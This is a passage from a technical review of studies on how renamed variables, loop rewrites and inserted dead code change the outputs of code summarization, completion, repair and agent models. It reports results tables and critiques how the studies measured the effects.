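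The variables kept their names in that experiment, but renaming variables can also mislead a newer model. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder summarized a short piece of code as "compute the final price based on the ratio". After they renamed the variable `price` to `efg`, the summary was about retrieving "a random parameter". They chose this example to motivate their own method, so it doesn't show how often renaming a single variable has such an effect.

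In 2025, Le and colleagues ran a broader test of four large models on code from ClassEval, a set of Python classes, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming-competition problems. GPT-4o rated each summary from 1 to 5 on five qualities: whether it captured the purpose, covered the behavior, described the algorithm adequately, stayed faithful to the code and was clear. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-100 scale. The table gives the averages before and after renaming, with the change in points in parentheses.

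| Model | Classes (ClassEval) | Methods (ClassEval) | Competition code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 (−28.6) | 65.9 → 44.6 (−21.3) | 73.4 → 70.1 (−3.3) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 (−15.1) | 55.9 → 49.6 (−6.3) | 87.7 → 82.1 (−5.6) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 (−11.0) | 56.2 → 51.9 (−4.3) | 83.6 → 78.4 (−5.2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 (−19.8) | 56.0 → 48.1 (−7.9) | 77.5 → 78.2 (+0.7) |

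The paper's text does not match its table in places. For example, the text gives Llama 4 Maverick's last score as 80.2, which differs from the table. It also gives the average loss on competition code as less than three points, but the average calculated from the table is slightly more than three.

For whole classes, the four models scored within 1.5 points of each other on the original code but were 18 points apart after renaming. The post-renaming scores combine several schemes, including placeholders and misleading names, so they don't show how much of the loss came from missing information and how much from false information.

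Renaming had little effect on summaries of the competition code because the original names carried little information. The typical variable name had about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval. The structure of such programs often reveals their purpose. In one example, a loop compares each character of a text with the character at the same distance from the other end and writes the smaller of the two in both places. The models described this as turning the text into a palindrome whether or not the variables had their original names. The programmers in the first section who recognized quicksort despite its single-letter names also relied on structure.

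GPT-4o was one of the models tested, and it also scored the summaries. If it favored its own, that might help explain its lead of about ten points over the other models on original methods. However, it had no such lead on classes, and its own scores fell the most after renaming. The possible bias makes the models' ranking on methods less certain than the finding that all four lost points on ClassEval.

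### Near-synonyms, placeholders and misleading names

Shen and colleagues tested each naming scheme separately, asking models for one-sentence summaries of 600 functions from CodeSearchNet. They gave four instruction-following models from 2024 two examples in each prompt, and they fine-tuned four smaller models. They took the misleading names from randomly chosen programs. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with the change from the original score in parentheses.

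| Model | Original | Near-synonym | Placeholder | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.75 | 14.08 (−25%) | 14.97 (−20%) | 12.76 (−32%) |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 17.82 | 15.48 (−13%) | 15.28 (−14%) | 13.71 (−23%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 17.34 (−13%) | 15.94 (−20%) | 14.55 (−27%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 15.33 (−14%) | 14.44 (−19%) | 13.73 (−23%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B (fine-tuned) | 22.22 | 15.88 (−29%) | 13.63 (−39%) | 12.31 (−45%) |
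| CodeBERT (fine-tuned) | 19.50 | 13.24 (−32%) | 13.75 (−29%) | 9.84 (−50%) |
| CodeT5 (fine-tuned) | 22.64 | 16.98 (−25%) | 16.75 (−26%) | 11.69 (−48%) |
| GraphCodeBERT (fine-tuned) | 20.06 | 15.87 (−21%) | 12.98 (−35%) | 9.66 (−52%) |

Every model scored lower after every kind of renaming, and misleading names always gave the lowest score. The four larger models lost 14 to 20 percent of their original score with placeholders and 23 to 32 percent with misleading names. The fine-tuned models lost 26 to 39 percent with placeholders and 45 to 52 percent with misleading names.

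The larger models were not necessarily better at reading the code itself. On original names, three of the four fine-tuned models scored higher than any of the larger ones, probably because fine-tuning taught them how CodeSearchNet descriptions are worded. On placeholders, the two groups scored about the same, so the fine-tuned models' larger drop was partly due to their higher starting scores. The groups were clearly separated only on misleading names, where every larger model scored above every fine-tuned one.

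The loss from near-synonyms is surprisingly large, since they should preserve most of the meaning. GPT-3.5-turbo and CodeBERT even did worse with near-synonyms than with placeholders. Part of the loss may come from ROUGE-L, which doesn't count a synonym as a match when a summary picks it up from the new names. The replacement names may also have been poor synonyms, because Shen and colleagues took them from CodeBERT's suggestions, which can drift from the original meaning, as an earlier section showed.

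ROUGE-L alone can't show whether a misleading name made a summary wrong or only changed its wording. Shen and colleagues therefore compared each summary of misleadingly named code with three descriptions: the correct one, the donor program's, and an unrelated program's. The summaries were most similar to the correct description, followed by the donor's and then the unrelated one. The order was the same when the researchers used the model's own summaries of the original and donor programs for comparison. The misleading names thus shifted the summaries towards the wrong program, but only partly. The comparison measures similarity in wording, so it doesn't show how many summaries a reader would have called wrong.

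After the researchers had replaced local names with placeholders and added useless control code, hiding the names defined outside the snippet lowered ROUGE-L by only another 0.2 to 0.7 points. The effect of the useless code alone varied between models. Adding it to functions with their original names lowered DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score from 19.92 to 17.08 but raised GPT-3.5-turbo's slightly, from 18.75 to 19.04. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's drop was about 70 percent as large as its loss from placeholder names, so researchers who rename identifiers and insert code in the same test could easily attribute too much of the loss to the names.

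Rewrites selected for the damage they cause produce much larger drops. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Robustness Improvement on Code Summarization*, built a tool that searches for changes to Java code that mislead a given summarizer. It lowered the quality of the generated comments by at least 40 percent. The altered code still compiled and was about 0.8 similar to the original by their measure, but they describe it only as "semantically similar", so it may not behave identically. As with the names found by searching in the second section, the 40 percent figure is not comparable with the averages above.

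### Loop rewrites and newer models

The evidence about loops comes from small models. Rabin and colleagues tested loop exchange separately, but only for predicting method names, and Li and colleagues averaged it with other block rewrites. A search of recent preprints found no test of how loop rewrites alone affect summaries from a large language model. The closest match, *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), tests conversion from `for` to `while` separately on large models, but has them predict a program's output, not describe the program. The conversion also adds an index variable and a call to `len()`, so it changes more than the loop's structure.

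The search also found no renaming test of summaries from models released in 2026. The newest models in the experiments above, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick, date from 2025. The experiments published in 2026 used older models. They include the work by Shen and colleagues and *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning* (2026), which presents a training method for poorly readable code and illustrates it with DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from 2023.

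The scores that Shen and colleagues published are the most direct comparison for a current model, provided the test uses CodeSearchNet functions, one-sentence summaries and the same version of ROUGE-L. However, CodeSearchNet consists of older public code that a newer model has probably seen in training, which is partly why Haldar and Hockenmaier left GPT-4 out of their experiments. A model that remembers a function may also remember its description, and renaming can make the function harder to recognize. Some of the measured loss would then come from failed recall rather than lost meaning. Testing on functions written after the model's training data ends avoids this problem, but the scores are then no longer directly comparable with the published ones.

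## How code completers respond

Renaming changes the correct answer as well as the input, because a completion has to use the names in the program. The effect on the score depends on the kind of completion.

### Next-token completion

Li and colleagues trained small Transformers for next-token completion on Java and Python functions from CodeSearchNet, which they also used for summarization. The input was a plain sequence of tokens for one version and the syntax tree for another. They scored the models by the mean reciprocal rank of the correct token over all positions. The table shows how much three groups of rewrites changed the scores, as a percentage of the original.

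| Group of rewrites | Java, plain | Python, plain | Java, tree | Python, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | −9.5 | −8.7 | −8.8 | −6.2 |
| Insertions and deletions | −10.6 | −12.4 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| Blocks (loops and `if` statements) | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In Java, renaming lowered the plain model's score from 0.717 to 0.649, while block rewrites lowered it by less than 0.01. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The body of `count_long`, the function from the first section, begins with `total = 0`. A model that has read the function's name can rank `total` highly because programmers often use that name for a running count. With placeholder names, the correct token is `var2`, and only the numbering of the earlier names suggests it. A person couldn't guess an arbitrary name either, so a low rank there doesn't mean the model misunderstood the program.

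When a name occurs again, as in `total += 1`, the model can copy it from an earlier line in both versions, so a lower score there would be better evidence that the model had lost track of the variables than a lower score at the name's first occurrence. Li and colleagues average over all the tokens to predict and give no separate score for the renamed ones. If renamed tokens made up 30 percent of the total and the scores for all other tokens stayed the same, the overall fall of 0.068 would correspond to a fall of about 0.23 on the renamed tokens. The same overall fall could also come from a smaller loss spread over the whole program. Anyone who repeats the test should report separate scores for the first occurrence of each renamed identifier, its later occurrences and all other tokens.

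The same arithmetic helps explain the small effect of block rewrites. Changing a loop header replaces only a few of a function's tokens, so even a large loss on the new header would hardly change the average.

Insertions hurt the plain model more than renaming did. Unrelated comments and useless statements add tokens that are hard to predict from the preceding code, and the average may include these tokens. Insertions also move the rest of the program to later positions. When Li and colleagues had the plain model represent token order by the distance between tokens, its performance loss from insertions and deletions shrank to 5.4 percent in Java and 3.7 percent in Python. Its loss from renaming stayed at 9.8 and 8.5 percent, so the two losses probably have different causes.

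Giving the model the syntax tree reduced the drop in score from renaming only a little in Java and somewhat more in Python. The tree model still scored 0.720 on renamed Java code, the same as the plain model on the original names. However, a syntax tree also contains grammatical labels, which renaming does not change. If the tree model also had to predict those labels, they would raise its score and make the drop look smaller.

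### Function completion, one rewrite at a time

Unit tests avoid the problem of unpredictable names, because a function can pass them no matter what its local variables are called. In *ReCode*, Wang and colleagues gave each model a function's description, its first line and the first half of a correct solution. They applied one rewrite at a time to the code and tested the completed functions.

The table gives the Robust Drop, the percentage by which the worst-case score falls below the original pass rate. CodeGen-16B-mono and InCoder-6B are code models from 2022 with about 16 and 6 billion parameters, respectively. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, larger than HumanEval.

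| Rewrite | CodeGen, HumanEval | InCoder, HumanEval | CodeGen, MBPP | InCoder, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 2.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |
| Swap operands | 6.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rename one variable, natural name | 5.6 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 15.1 |
| Rename one variable, `VAR_0` | 10.0 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 22.5 |
| Rename one variable, random string | 14.4 | 52.8 | 25.4 | 42.3 |
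| Insert dead code | 71.1 | 75.5 | 90.3 | 94.7 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, and CodeGen solved 90 of them before any rewrite. Differences of a few percent in the HumanEval columns therefore amount to only a few problems. A 2.2 percent drop, for example, is a net loss of two. CodeGen solved five fewer problems with the natural name, nine fewer with `VAR_0`, 13 fewer with the random string and 64 fewer with dead code.

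The published figures give a rough count of the problems that changed between solved and unsolved. With `VAR_0`, CodeGen lost ten problems and gained one. With the loop exchange, ten problems changed on at least one version, and at most six of those were losses.

The reported drop for the loop rewrite probably understates the drop on programs that contain loops. Wang and colleagues use the same original pass rate for every rewrite, which implies that the loop score also covers problems with no loop in the visible half. The paper does not give the number of problems that the loop rewrite changed, so readers cannot correct for this from the published tables.

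Replacing the loop with an equivalent one hurt InCoder's performance on HumanEval as much as renaming a variable to `VAR_0`. The very small effect of the loop change on CodeGen was therefore not typical of code models of that time.

Random strings appear to be much worse than `VAR_0`, especially for InCoder, partly because of how the worst-case score is computed. The score covers five versions of each problem for rewrites that involve chance, but only one for renaming to `VAR_0`, which always gives the same result. If each random string made InCoder fail on 13.2 percent of the problems it could solve, the same share as `VAR_0`, and the failures were independent, InCoder would fail at least one of the five versions for 1 − 0.868⁵, or about 51 percent, of those problems. The measured drop was 52.8 percent. Random strings may thus be no worse for InCoder than a placeholder, but checking this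 would require a score averaged over the five versions.

The same calculation predicts a drop of about 41 percent for CodeGen, far more than the measured 14.4 percent. Its failures were either less independent or less frequent with random strings than with `VAR_0`.

All these experiments renamed only the most frequent variable, and the prompt still contained a description of what the function should do. Both choices limit how much a new name can affect the completion.

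### Dead code and the claim about syntax

Wang and colleagues conclude that code generation models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. Their score for the syntax category counts a problem as solved only if the model solves it under all six rewrites in the table. On HumanEval, the drop for the whole category equaled the drop for dead code alone, at 71.1 percent for CodeGen and 75.5 percent for InCoder. The other five rewrites therefore caused no failures on problems that the models still solved with dead code added. On MBPP, they added only about three percentage points to the drop for each model.

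The ranking changes when dead code is left out. Among the other syntax rewrites, random strings lowered CodeGen's pass rate on HumanEval the most, by 14.4 percent. Random capital letters in the description lowered it by 42.0 percent, as did stray or missing spaces. The published tables do not give a combined score for the five remaining syntax rewrites, but their separate effects offer little support for a special weakness to syntax changes.

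Wang and colleagues give an example of dead code causing a completion to fail. The function `change_base` converts a number to another base, and the half shown to the model ends with `while x > 0:`. CodeGen completed the original correctly, adding the two lines that build the result and shrink `x`. The rewrite then inserted a loop that runs zero times and contains `return ret`, directly before the point where the model had to continue. This time CodeGen produced only an empty line. The finished program never stops for a positive `x`, because nothing in the loop changes it. They note that dead code is especially misleading directly before the completion.

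Some of the inserted code may also be invalid. In the paper's illustration, the tool adds `if False:` followed by `break` before the loop in `remove_Occ`. Current versions of Python reject a `break` outside a loop, even in a block that never runs, so no completion of that program could pass a test. Older versions accepted such code. The effect on the scores depends on which version of Python ran the tests and how often the tool produced code like this.

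The worst-case rule explains only part of the large drop. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues made one version per rewrite, rather than five versions, and sampled 100 answers for each prompt. CodeGen's pass rate on HumanEval still fell by 55 percent across the syntax category.

One of the formatting rewrites adds an empty line to the end of the prompt, which does not change its meaning. Like the rewrite that replaces the most important variable name with the placeholder `VAR_0`, it has only one version. The empty line lowered CodeGen's pass rate by 2.2 percent on HumanEval and 8.1 percent on MBPP, and InCoder's by 11.3 and 28.9 percent. The placeholder lowered InCoder's pass rate on MBPP by less, 22.5 percent. Much of the older models' apparent reliance on names may therefore be a general sensitivity to unfamiliar text.

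An average pass rate can hide this sensitivity. Wang and colleagues asked the models to write whole MBPP functions from a description and a first line, and changed only the style of the function names, such as `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`. CodeGen-16B-mono's pass rate rose from 40.7 to 40.8 percent, but its result changed on 7.1 percent of the problems, about 34 from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. For `remove_lowercase`, the model wrote a correct function that kept only the capital letters, but for `removeLowercase` it wrote one that turned the whole text into lowercase.

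### Completion without a description

Shen and colleagues left out the description, so the models had to infer the function's purpose from its first line and the beginning of its body. They also renamed every identifier that their rule allowed. The table shows pass rates on HumanEval, with the change from the original in parentheses.

| Model | Original | Near-synonym | Placeholder | Misleading |
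|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 (−8%) | 65.4 (−2%) | 55.5 (−17%) |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 62.2 | 52.3 (−16%) | 58.3 (−6%) | 40.9 (−34%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 (−4%) | 89.4 (+4%) | 57.5 (−33%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 (−13%) | 83.9 (−5%) | 73.2 (−17%) |

Misleading names gave the lowest pass rate for every model, just as they gave the lowest scores for summaries. Surprisingly, all four models did better with placeholders, which carry no meaning, than with near-synonyms, which should keep most of the original meaning. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names.

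Shen and colleagues suggest that the renamed identifiers are only a small part of the input, and that the operations, constants and data flow remain available. Placeholders are also neutral and consistent, whereas a near-synonym can introduce a new meaning. Shen and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately, but it fits the weakness of CodeBERT's synonyms, which can drift from the original meaning.

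The differences are small in absolute terms. Shen and colleagues used only HumanEval problems with long enough solutions, and the published pass rates are consistent with a set of 127 problems (85 of 127 is 66.9 percent). DeepSeek-Coder-V2's gain with placeholders would then be about four problems, which could easily be chance. All four models did worse with near-synonyms than with placeholders, by about five problems to nine or ten. But they probably all received the same synonyms, so a few badly chosen names could have lowered every model's pass rate.

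Placeholders lower these four models' ROUGE-L scores by 14 to 20 percent in summarization, but lower their pass rates by at most 6 percent in completion. The two percentages measure different things, and ROUGE-L penalizes a correct summary that uses different words from the reference. Still, one would expect this difference if the visible code often contains enough information to finish a function but less often indicates the words a person would use to describe it.

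One case shows how a misleading name can override the code. The original function, `mean_absolute_deviation`, computes how far the numbers in a list lie from their mean, on average. Its visible half calculates the mean. After Shen and colleagues gave it the names of an unrelated program, it began:

```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line still computes the mean of the list. GPT-3.5-turbo, however, overwrote the mean stored in `even_count` and continued with code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference between the two counts. The model completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. Shen and colleagues chose the example from problems that the model had solved under the original names and failed after renaming, so it does not show how common the error is.

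### Swapped names

In another version of the same function, Shen and colleagues swapped the names of the function and its variable. The function was now called `mean`, and its first line stored the mean in a variable called `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function by returning that variable, so it computed the mean, as its new name suggests, instead of the mean absolute deviation that the original program computes. The failure is partly a matter of interpretation, because without a description, nothing in the visible half indicates that the function should calculate the deviation. A person who saw only those two lines might well make the same choice.

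Swapping the names of functions that are built into Python gives a cleaner test, because the visible code determines the right answer:

```python
min, max = max, min

def cheapest(prices):
    return
```

After the first line, `max` returns the smallest value in a list and `min` returns the largest. The correct continuation is therefore `max(prices)`, although in nearly all other Python code it would be `min(prices)`. A model can only get this right if it uses the first line to interpret the later names.

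In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of swap on several families of language models, including CodeGen. The models preferred the continuation that is usual in code, even though the swap had made it wrong. In some families, the larger models were also more confident in the wrong answer, because they were better at predicting typical code.

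Such a swap is an extreme case, since hardly any programmer would write that first line. It also differs from renaming a local variable to a placeholder, which removes a clue, because the swap makes a very strong clue false. The swap is therefore closer to the misleading names of Shen and colleagues than to their placeholders. The result dates from 2023, and a newer model may well handle the swap correctly. Repeating the test takes little work because each program needs only one extra line and a consistent exchange of two names.

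### Renamed examples in the prompt

Code completion tools often put related code into the prompt along with the unfinished function. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of renaming the identifiers in that related code. The study ran GPT-4o-mini, two general Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on 362 programming-contest problems from LeetCode and 1,427 functions from real software projects.

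For the contest problems, the extra code was a correct solution to the problem the model had to solve. Showing it raised the pass rate by 33 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the language was Python or Java. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass rate in Python rose from 55.3 to 98.6 percent. Li, Chen and colleagues then changed the solution in eight ways. They renamed functions and variables to numbered placeholders, removed indentation or line breaks, replaced programming symbols with English phrases, and swapped `for` and `while` loops.

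Removing descriptive variable names lowered the pass rate by up to 30 points, more than half the gain that the original solution had produced in any contest setting. Names mattered much more than formatting or the group of changes that included the loop exchange. The researchers confirmed by running the renamed solution that it was still correct, so a model that copied it word for word would have passed the tests. The models apparently used the variable names to recognize that the example answered the question, or to follow it closely enough to reproduce it.

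One study compared several naming styles, including short descriptive names, long descriptive names of about three words, common names unrelated to the variable's purpose, and combinations of three such common names. Clear meaning mattered more than length or following the language's naming conventions, and the unrelated names were especially harmful in Python. A concise name that fits can therefore be as useful to a model as a long one.

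The experiment only partly resembles code completion. The model received the renamed code as a reference alongside a task description that kept its original words. In ordinary completion, the model has to continue the renamed code itself and match its names. The 30-point figure is the largest loss among several models and tasks, so it is not comparable with the averages in the tables above.

Tests of commercial tools can change the description instead of the code. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023), Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues asked GitHub Copilot, a widely used completion tool, to write 892 Java methods from their descriptions, then reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning. Copilot's code changed in about 46 percent of cases. This method is practical when experimenters cannot inspect a tool's model, and the same procedure would work with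 renamed code. However, the 46 percent figure applies only to changes in English wording, and the changed code was not necessarily wrong.

### Repairing short programs

Program repair is a related task in which a model also writes code that has to pass tests. Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, applied eight rewrites to 164 short Java programs with deliberately inserted bugs. They tested five older models (two versions of PLBART and three of CodeT5) that other researchers had fine-tuned for repair. Each model proposed ten repairs per bug, and a bug counted as fixed if any of them worked.

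One rewrite applied to only seven programs, but its published pass rates include 12.5 and 22.2 percent, which are impossible as shares of seven. The figures fit a formula that divides the number of repaired programs by the total number of programs plus the number repaired. One repaired program out of seven then gives 1/8, or 12.5 percent, and two give 2/9, or 22.2 percent. The table assumes this formula to convert the rates for two rewrites back into numbers of repaired programs.

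| Model | Rename one local variable (100 programs) | Exchange `for` and `while` (142 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| PLBART-base | 17 → 7 | 34 → 32 |
| PLBART-large | 28 → 11 | 48 → 44 |
| CodeT5-small | 24 → 9 | 39 → 31 |
| CodeT5-base | 33 → 14 | 50 → 44 |
| CodeT5-large | 31 → 13 | 56 → 52 |

The models lost 58 to 63 percent of their successful repairs when one local variable was renamed, and 6 to 21 percent after the loop exchange. The published drops are slightly smaller, at 50.5 to 57.3 percent for renaming and 4.8 to 16.8 percent for loops, because the rates were calculated differently. Renaming caused the larger drop under both calculations.

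The large loss from renaming a local variable is hard to explain. A language model proposed natural new names, and the tool changed only one variable per program. When Rabbi and Yang renamed one parameter by the same method, the published rates changed by less than 6 percent in either direction. They attribute the large loss to the models' reliance on naming patterns from training, but that reliance should cause a similar loss for parameters. Until someone explains the difference, the experiment is weak evidence that renaming a local variable halves a model's ability to repair code.

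### Agents that repair whole software projects

Mahmud and colleagues tested agents on software projects that they had rewritten without changing the projects' behaviour. An agent receives a description of a problem in a project, then searches the files, edits them and runs commands to try to solve it. The results show how newer models cope with altered code, but they do not measure code completion, because the agents' task is much broader.

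Each agent paired one of four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.5) with a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. The scaffold was either mini-SWE agent or the more elaborate OpenCode. The 54 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems with tests, for a total of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and collection.

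The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, by up to 6.7 percentage points. In six of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change excluded zero. If the rewrites had no effect, about one of the 16 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance, so the rewrites probably have a small effect. No pairing of model and scaffold showed a significant loss on both collections, so the effect is not uniform.

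The drop in a model's score depended on the scaffold and the benchmark, so a test in one scaffold is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost only 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent but 5.2 with OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study. Averaged over the four models, scores fell by 1.3 points with mini-SWE agent and 1.7 with OpenCode on Verified, and by 1.9 and 3.7 points respectively on Pro.

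The selection of tasks also affects these figures. Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, because a drop is measurable only where an agent succeeds. The results provide little evidence about harder tasks, which an agent might solve only occasionally.

Cost rose more consistently than failures did. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the agents' token cost rose in all eight combinations, by as much as 23.0 percent, while the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9 percent. The added cost came mostly from agents reading more text at each step, probably because the inserted code had made the files longer. On SWE-bench Pro, cost increased clearly only with OpenCode. An agent can therefore reach the same solution after a rewrite but cost more to use, which a pass rate does not measure.

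Mahmud and colleagues also read the records of 20 runs to see what went wrong. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched a project for a word from the problem description and found several useless assignments that the rewriting tool had inserted. In another, Kimi saw a test fail on code containing a split string, wrongly blamed the split, and submitted its faulty repair without trying again. MiniMax noticed in a project's history that the latest change had introduced the odd-looking code, and undid that change before making its final edits. An agent that does this repairs the original code, so its success is weak evidence of how well it handles rewritten code.

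These results don't separate the effect of renaming variables from that of rewriting `for` loops, because each project received three of the 14 kinds of change at random. The chance that a project received neither change is C(12, 3) / C(14, 3) = 220/364, or about 60 percent. Most of the rewritten projects therefore probably contained neither, and the drop of up to 6.7 points also reflects planted methods, dead code and double negations. Measuring the effect of renaming on agents would require running the same tasks with renaming as the only change.

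## What the size of the effect says about what the models learned

A drop in a model's score after renaming shows that the names affected its answers, but not why. The model may have lost information that only the names contained, which would make the task harder for a person too, or it may have relied on a name even though the code contradicted it. Two models can lose the same number of points for different reasons.

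### Four explanations for a drop

The following function adds a 20 percent sales tax to a price.

```python
def add_tax(price):
    return price * 1.2
```

With placeholder names, the function returns `para0 * 1.2`, and nothing in it mentions tax. A model that can no longer explain the function is missing information that the renamed code doesn't contain.

A false name can also influence a model more than the code does. For example, a model may say that a function named `smallest` finds the smallest number in a list, even though the code clearly returns the largest.

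Names may also help a model retrieve a function and its description memorized from its training data. After a rename, the model may have to infer the answer from the code instead.

Finally, models may do worse on renamed code simply because it is unfamiliar. Names such as `lIlI` are rare and break into unusual tokens, and any unusual text may lower a model's performance, regardless of its meaning.

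Several of these causes can act on the same program, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The name held information that the code lacks | Summaries become vaguer, but answers that the code determines stay the same | Ask a question that the code alone can answer |
| A misleading name outweighed the code | Answers move towards the false meaning, and misleading names do more damage than placeholders | Offer the model the correct description and the one that the false name suggests |
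| The name triggered recall | With the original names, the model sometimes gives a remembered answer to a changed question | Change the input and count the answers that fit the old input |
| The text looked unfamiliar | Odd spellings do damage even when the code determines the answer | Compare placeholders with random or look-alike strings |

### When the output should stay the same

Renaming identifiers doesn't change the answer to a question about behaviour alone, such as what `add_tax(50)` returns or whether a variable holds a list. A model that changes a correct answer to such a question after a rename has made a mistake.

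Renaming identifiers can hide the purpose of a line of code. Multiplying by 1.2 could add a tax, add a service charge or convert imperial gallons to US gallons. If a model still described `para0 * 1.2` as adding tax, it would be guessing or remembering, so an unchanged summary would be a bad sign here. It is fairer to let the summary become vaguer, such as "multiplies a number by 1.2", as long as it doesn't become false. Scores based on shared words can't check this because they penalize vague and false summaries alike.

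### How much weight a name deserves

Ignoring names entirely would be a poor strategy, because programmers usually choose names that fit. An invented case shows how a reader could combine a name with code that contradicts it. Suppose a function has either purpose A or purpose B, and both are equally likely at first. Its name is 20 times as likely to appear on a function with purpose A as on one with purpose B. Its code is 50 times as likely under B as under A. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once the purpose is fixed, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

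odds of B against A = 50 / 20 = 2.5

probability of B = 2.5 / (2.5 + 1) ≈ 71%

A sound reader therefore favors B but remains unsure. A second reader, given the same text, halves the weight of the code's evidence on a logarithmic scale, which reduces it from a factor of 50 to the square root of 50, about 7.1. The odds of A against B are then 20 / 7.1, or about 2.8, so this reader gives A a probability of about 74 percent and favors it over B.

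The table gives each reader's confidence in B, the correct purpose, under three kinds of name.

| Name | Sound reader | Reader who underweights the code |
|---|---|---|
| Favors B by 20 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Placeholder | 98% | 88% |
| Favors A by 20 to 1 | 71% | 26% |

The readers are almost indistinguishable when the name fits, so we can't learn much about how a model weighs its evidence from a high score on ordinary code. Both still choose B when the name is a placeholder. They choose differently only when the name is misleading, so misleading names are useful in tests even though programmers rarely write them.

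The sound reader also loses 27 points of confidence between the placeholder and the misleading name without making any error. If the name favored A by 100 to 1, even this reader would choose A, giving it a probability of 67 percent. So following a false name is evidence that a model weighs evidence poorly only if the code was clear. An experimenter can check whether it was clear by testing the same model on the same code with placeholders.

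### Do answers move towards the false meaning?

Shen and colleagues ran such a test. They gave functions the names of a donor program and asked models to choose between each function's own description and the donor's. The table shows how often the models chose correctly. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
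| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Placeholders lowered the scores of three of the four models by at most 0.4 points, so the code alone was nearly always enough for them to make the choice. Misleading names lowered the same models' scores by 20 to 25 points. Lost information can't explain this larger drop, because placeholders also remove the meaning of the original names. Unfamiliar text is an unlikely cause too, since the donor names are ordinary names from real programs. The models apparently gave the false names too much weight, though their choices still matched the code in about three quarters of the cases.

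The test is hard because a donor's function name often nearly repeats the donor's description. A function called `cheapest_price` that appears beside the description "Return the cheapest price" could mislead a person too. Shen and colleagues did not test human readers, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these errors a careful programmer would avoid.

The form of a question can exaggerate the effect of placeholders. In a related task, models judged whether a single description matched the code. GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct description for 77 percent of functions with their original names, 59 percent with placeholders and 39 percent with misleading names. It rejected every wrong description when the code had original names or placeholders. When it chose between two descriptions of code with placeholders, it was right 99 percent of the time. Much of its loss on the yes-or-no question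 therefore came from a greater tendency to answer no, some of which is reasonable when the code provides less information.

### Questions that the code alone can answer

To find out whether names matter when the code settles the answer, Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list. In code like the following, the answer doesn't depend on the name:

```python
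total = []
for row in rows:
    total.append(row.id)
```

The name `total` suggests a number, but the first line creates a list. The researchers selected 317 variables from 217 real projects where nearby code determined the variable's type, and removed comments and type annotations that would have revealed it. They then replaced each variable's name with a placeholder or a name that usually belongs to a different type. The models chose each variable's type from 15 options. The table shows their accuracy with the original names and how many percentage points it changed with each kind of new name.

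| Model | Accuracy with original name | Change with placeholder | Change with misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | −3.2 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 90.2% | 0 | −2.8 |

No change in performance from the original names was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with misleading names than with placeholders. The models therefore don't follow names regardless of the code. This fits the idea that placeholders hurt summaries partly by removing information, but the test is limited because it changed only one variable per program and left the other names intact. The evidence in the code was also so strong that a model could substantially underweight it and still pass. If `[]` favors "list" by a million to one, a model that takes the square root of those odds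 still favors "list" by a thousand to one, easily enough to overrule a misleading name.

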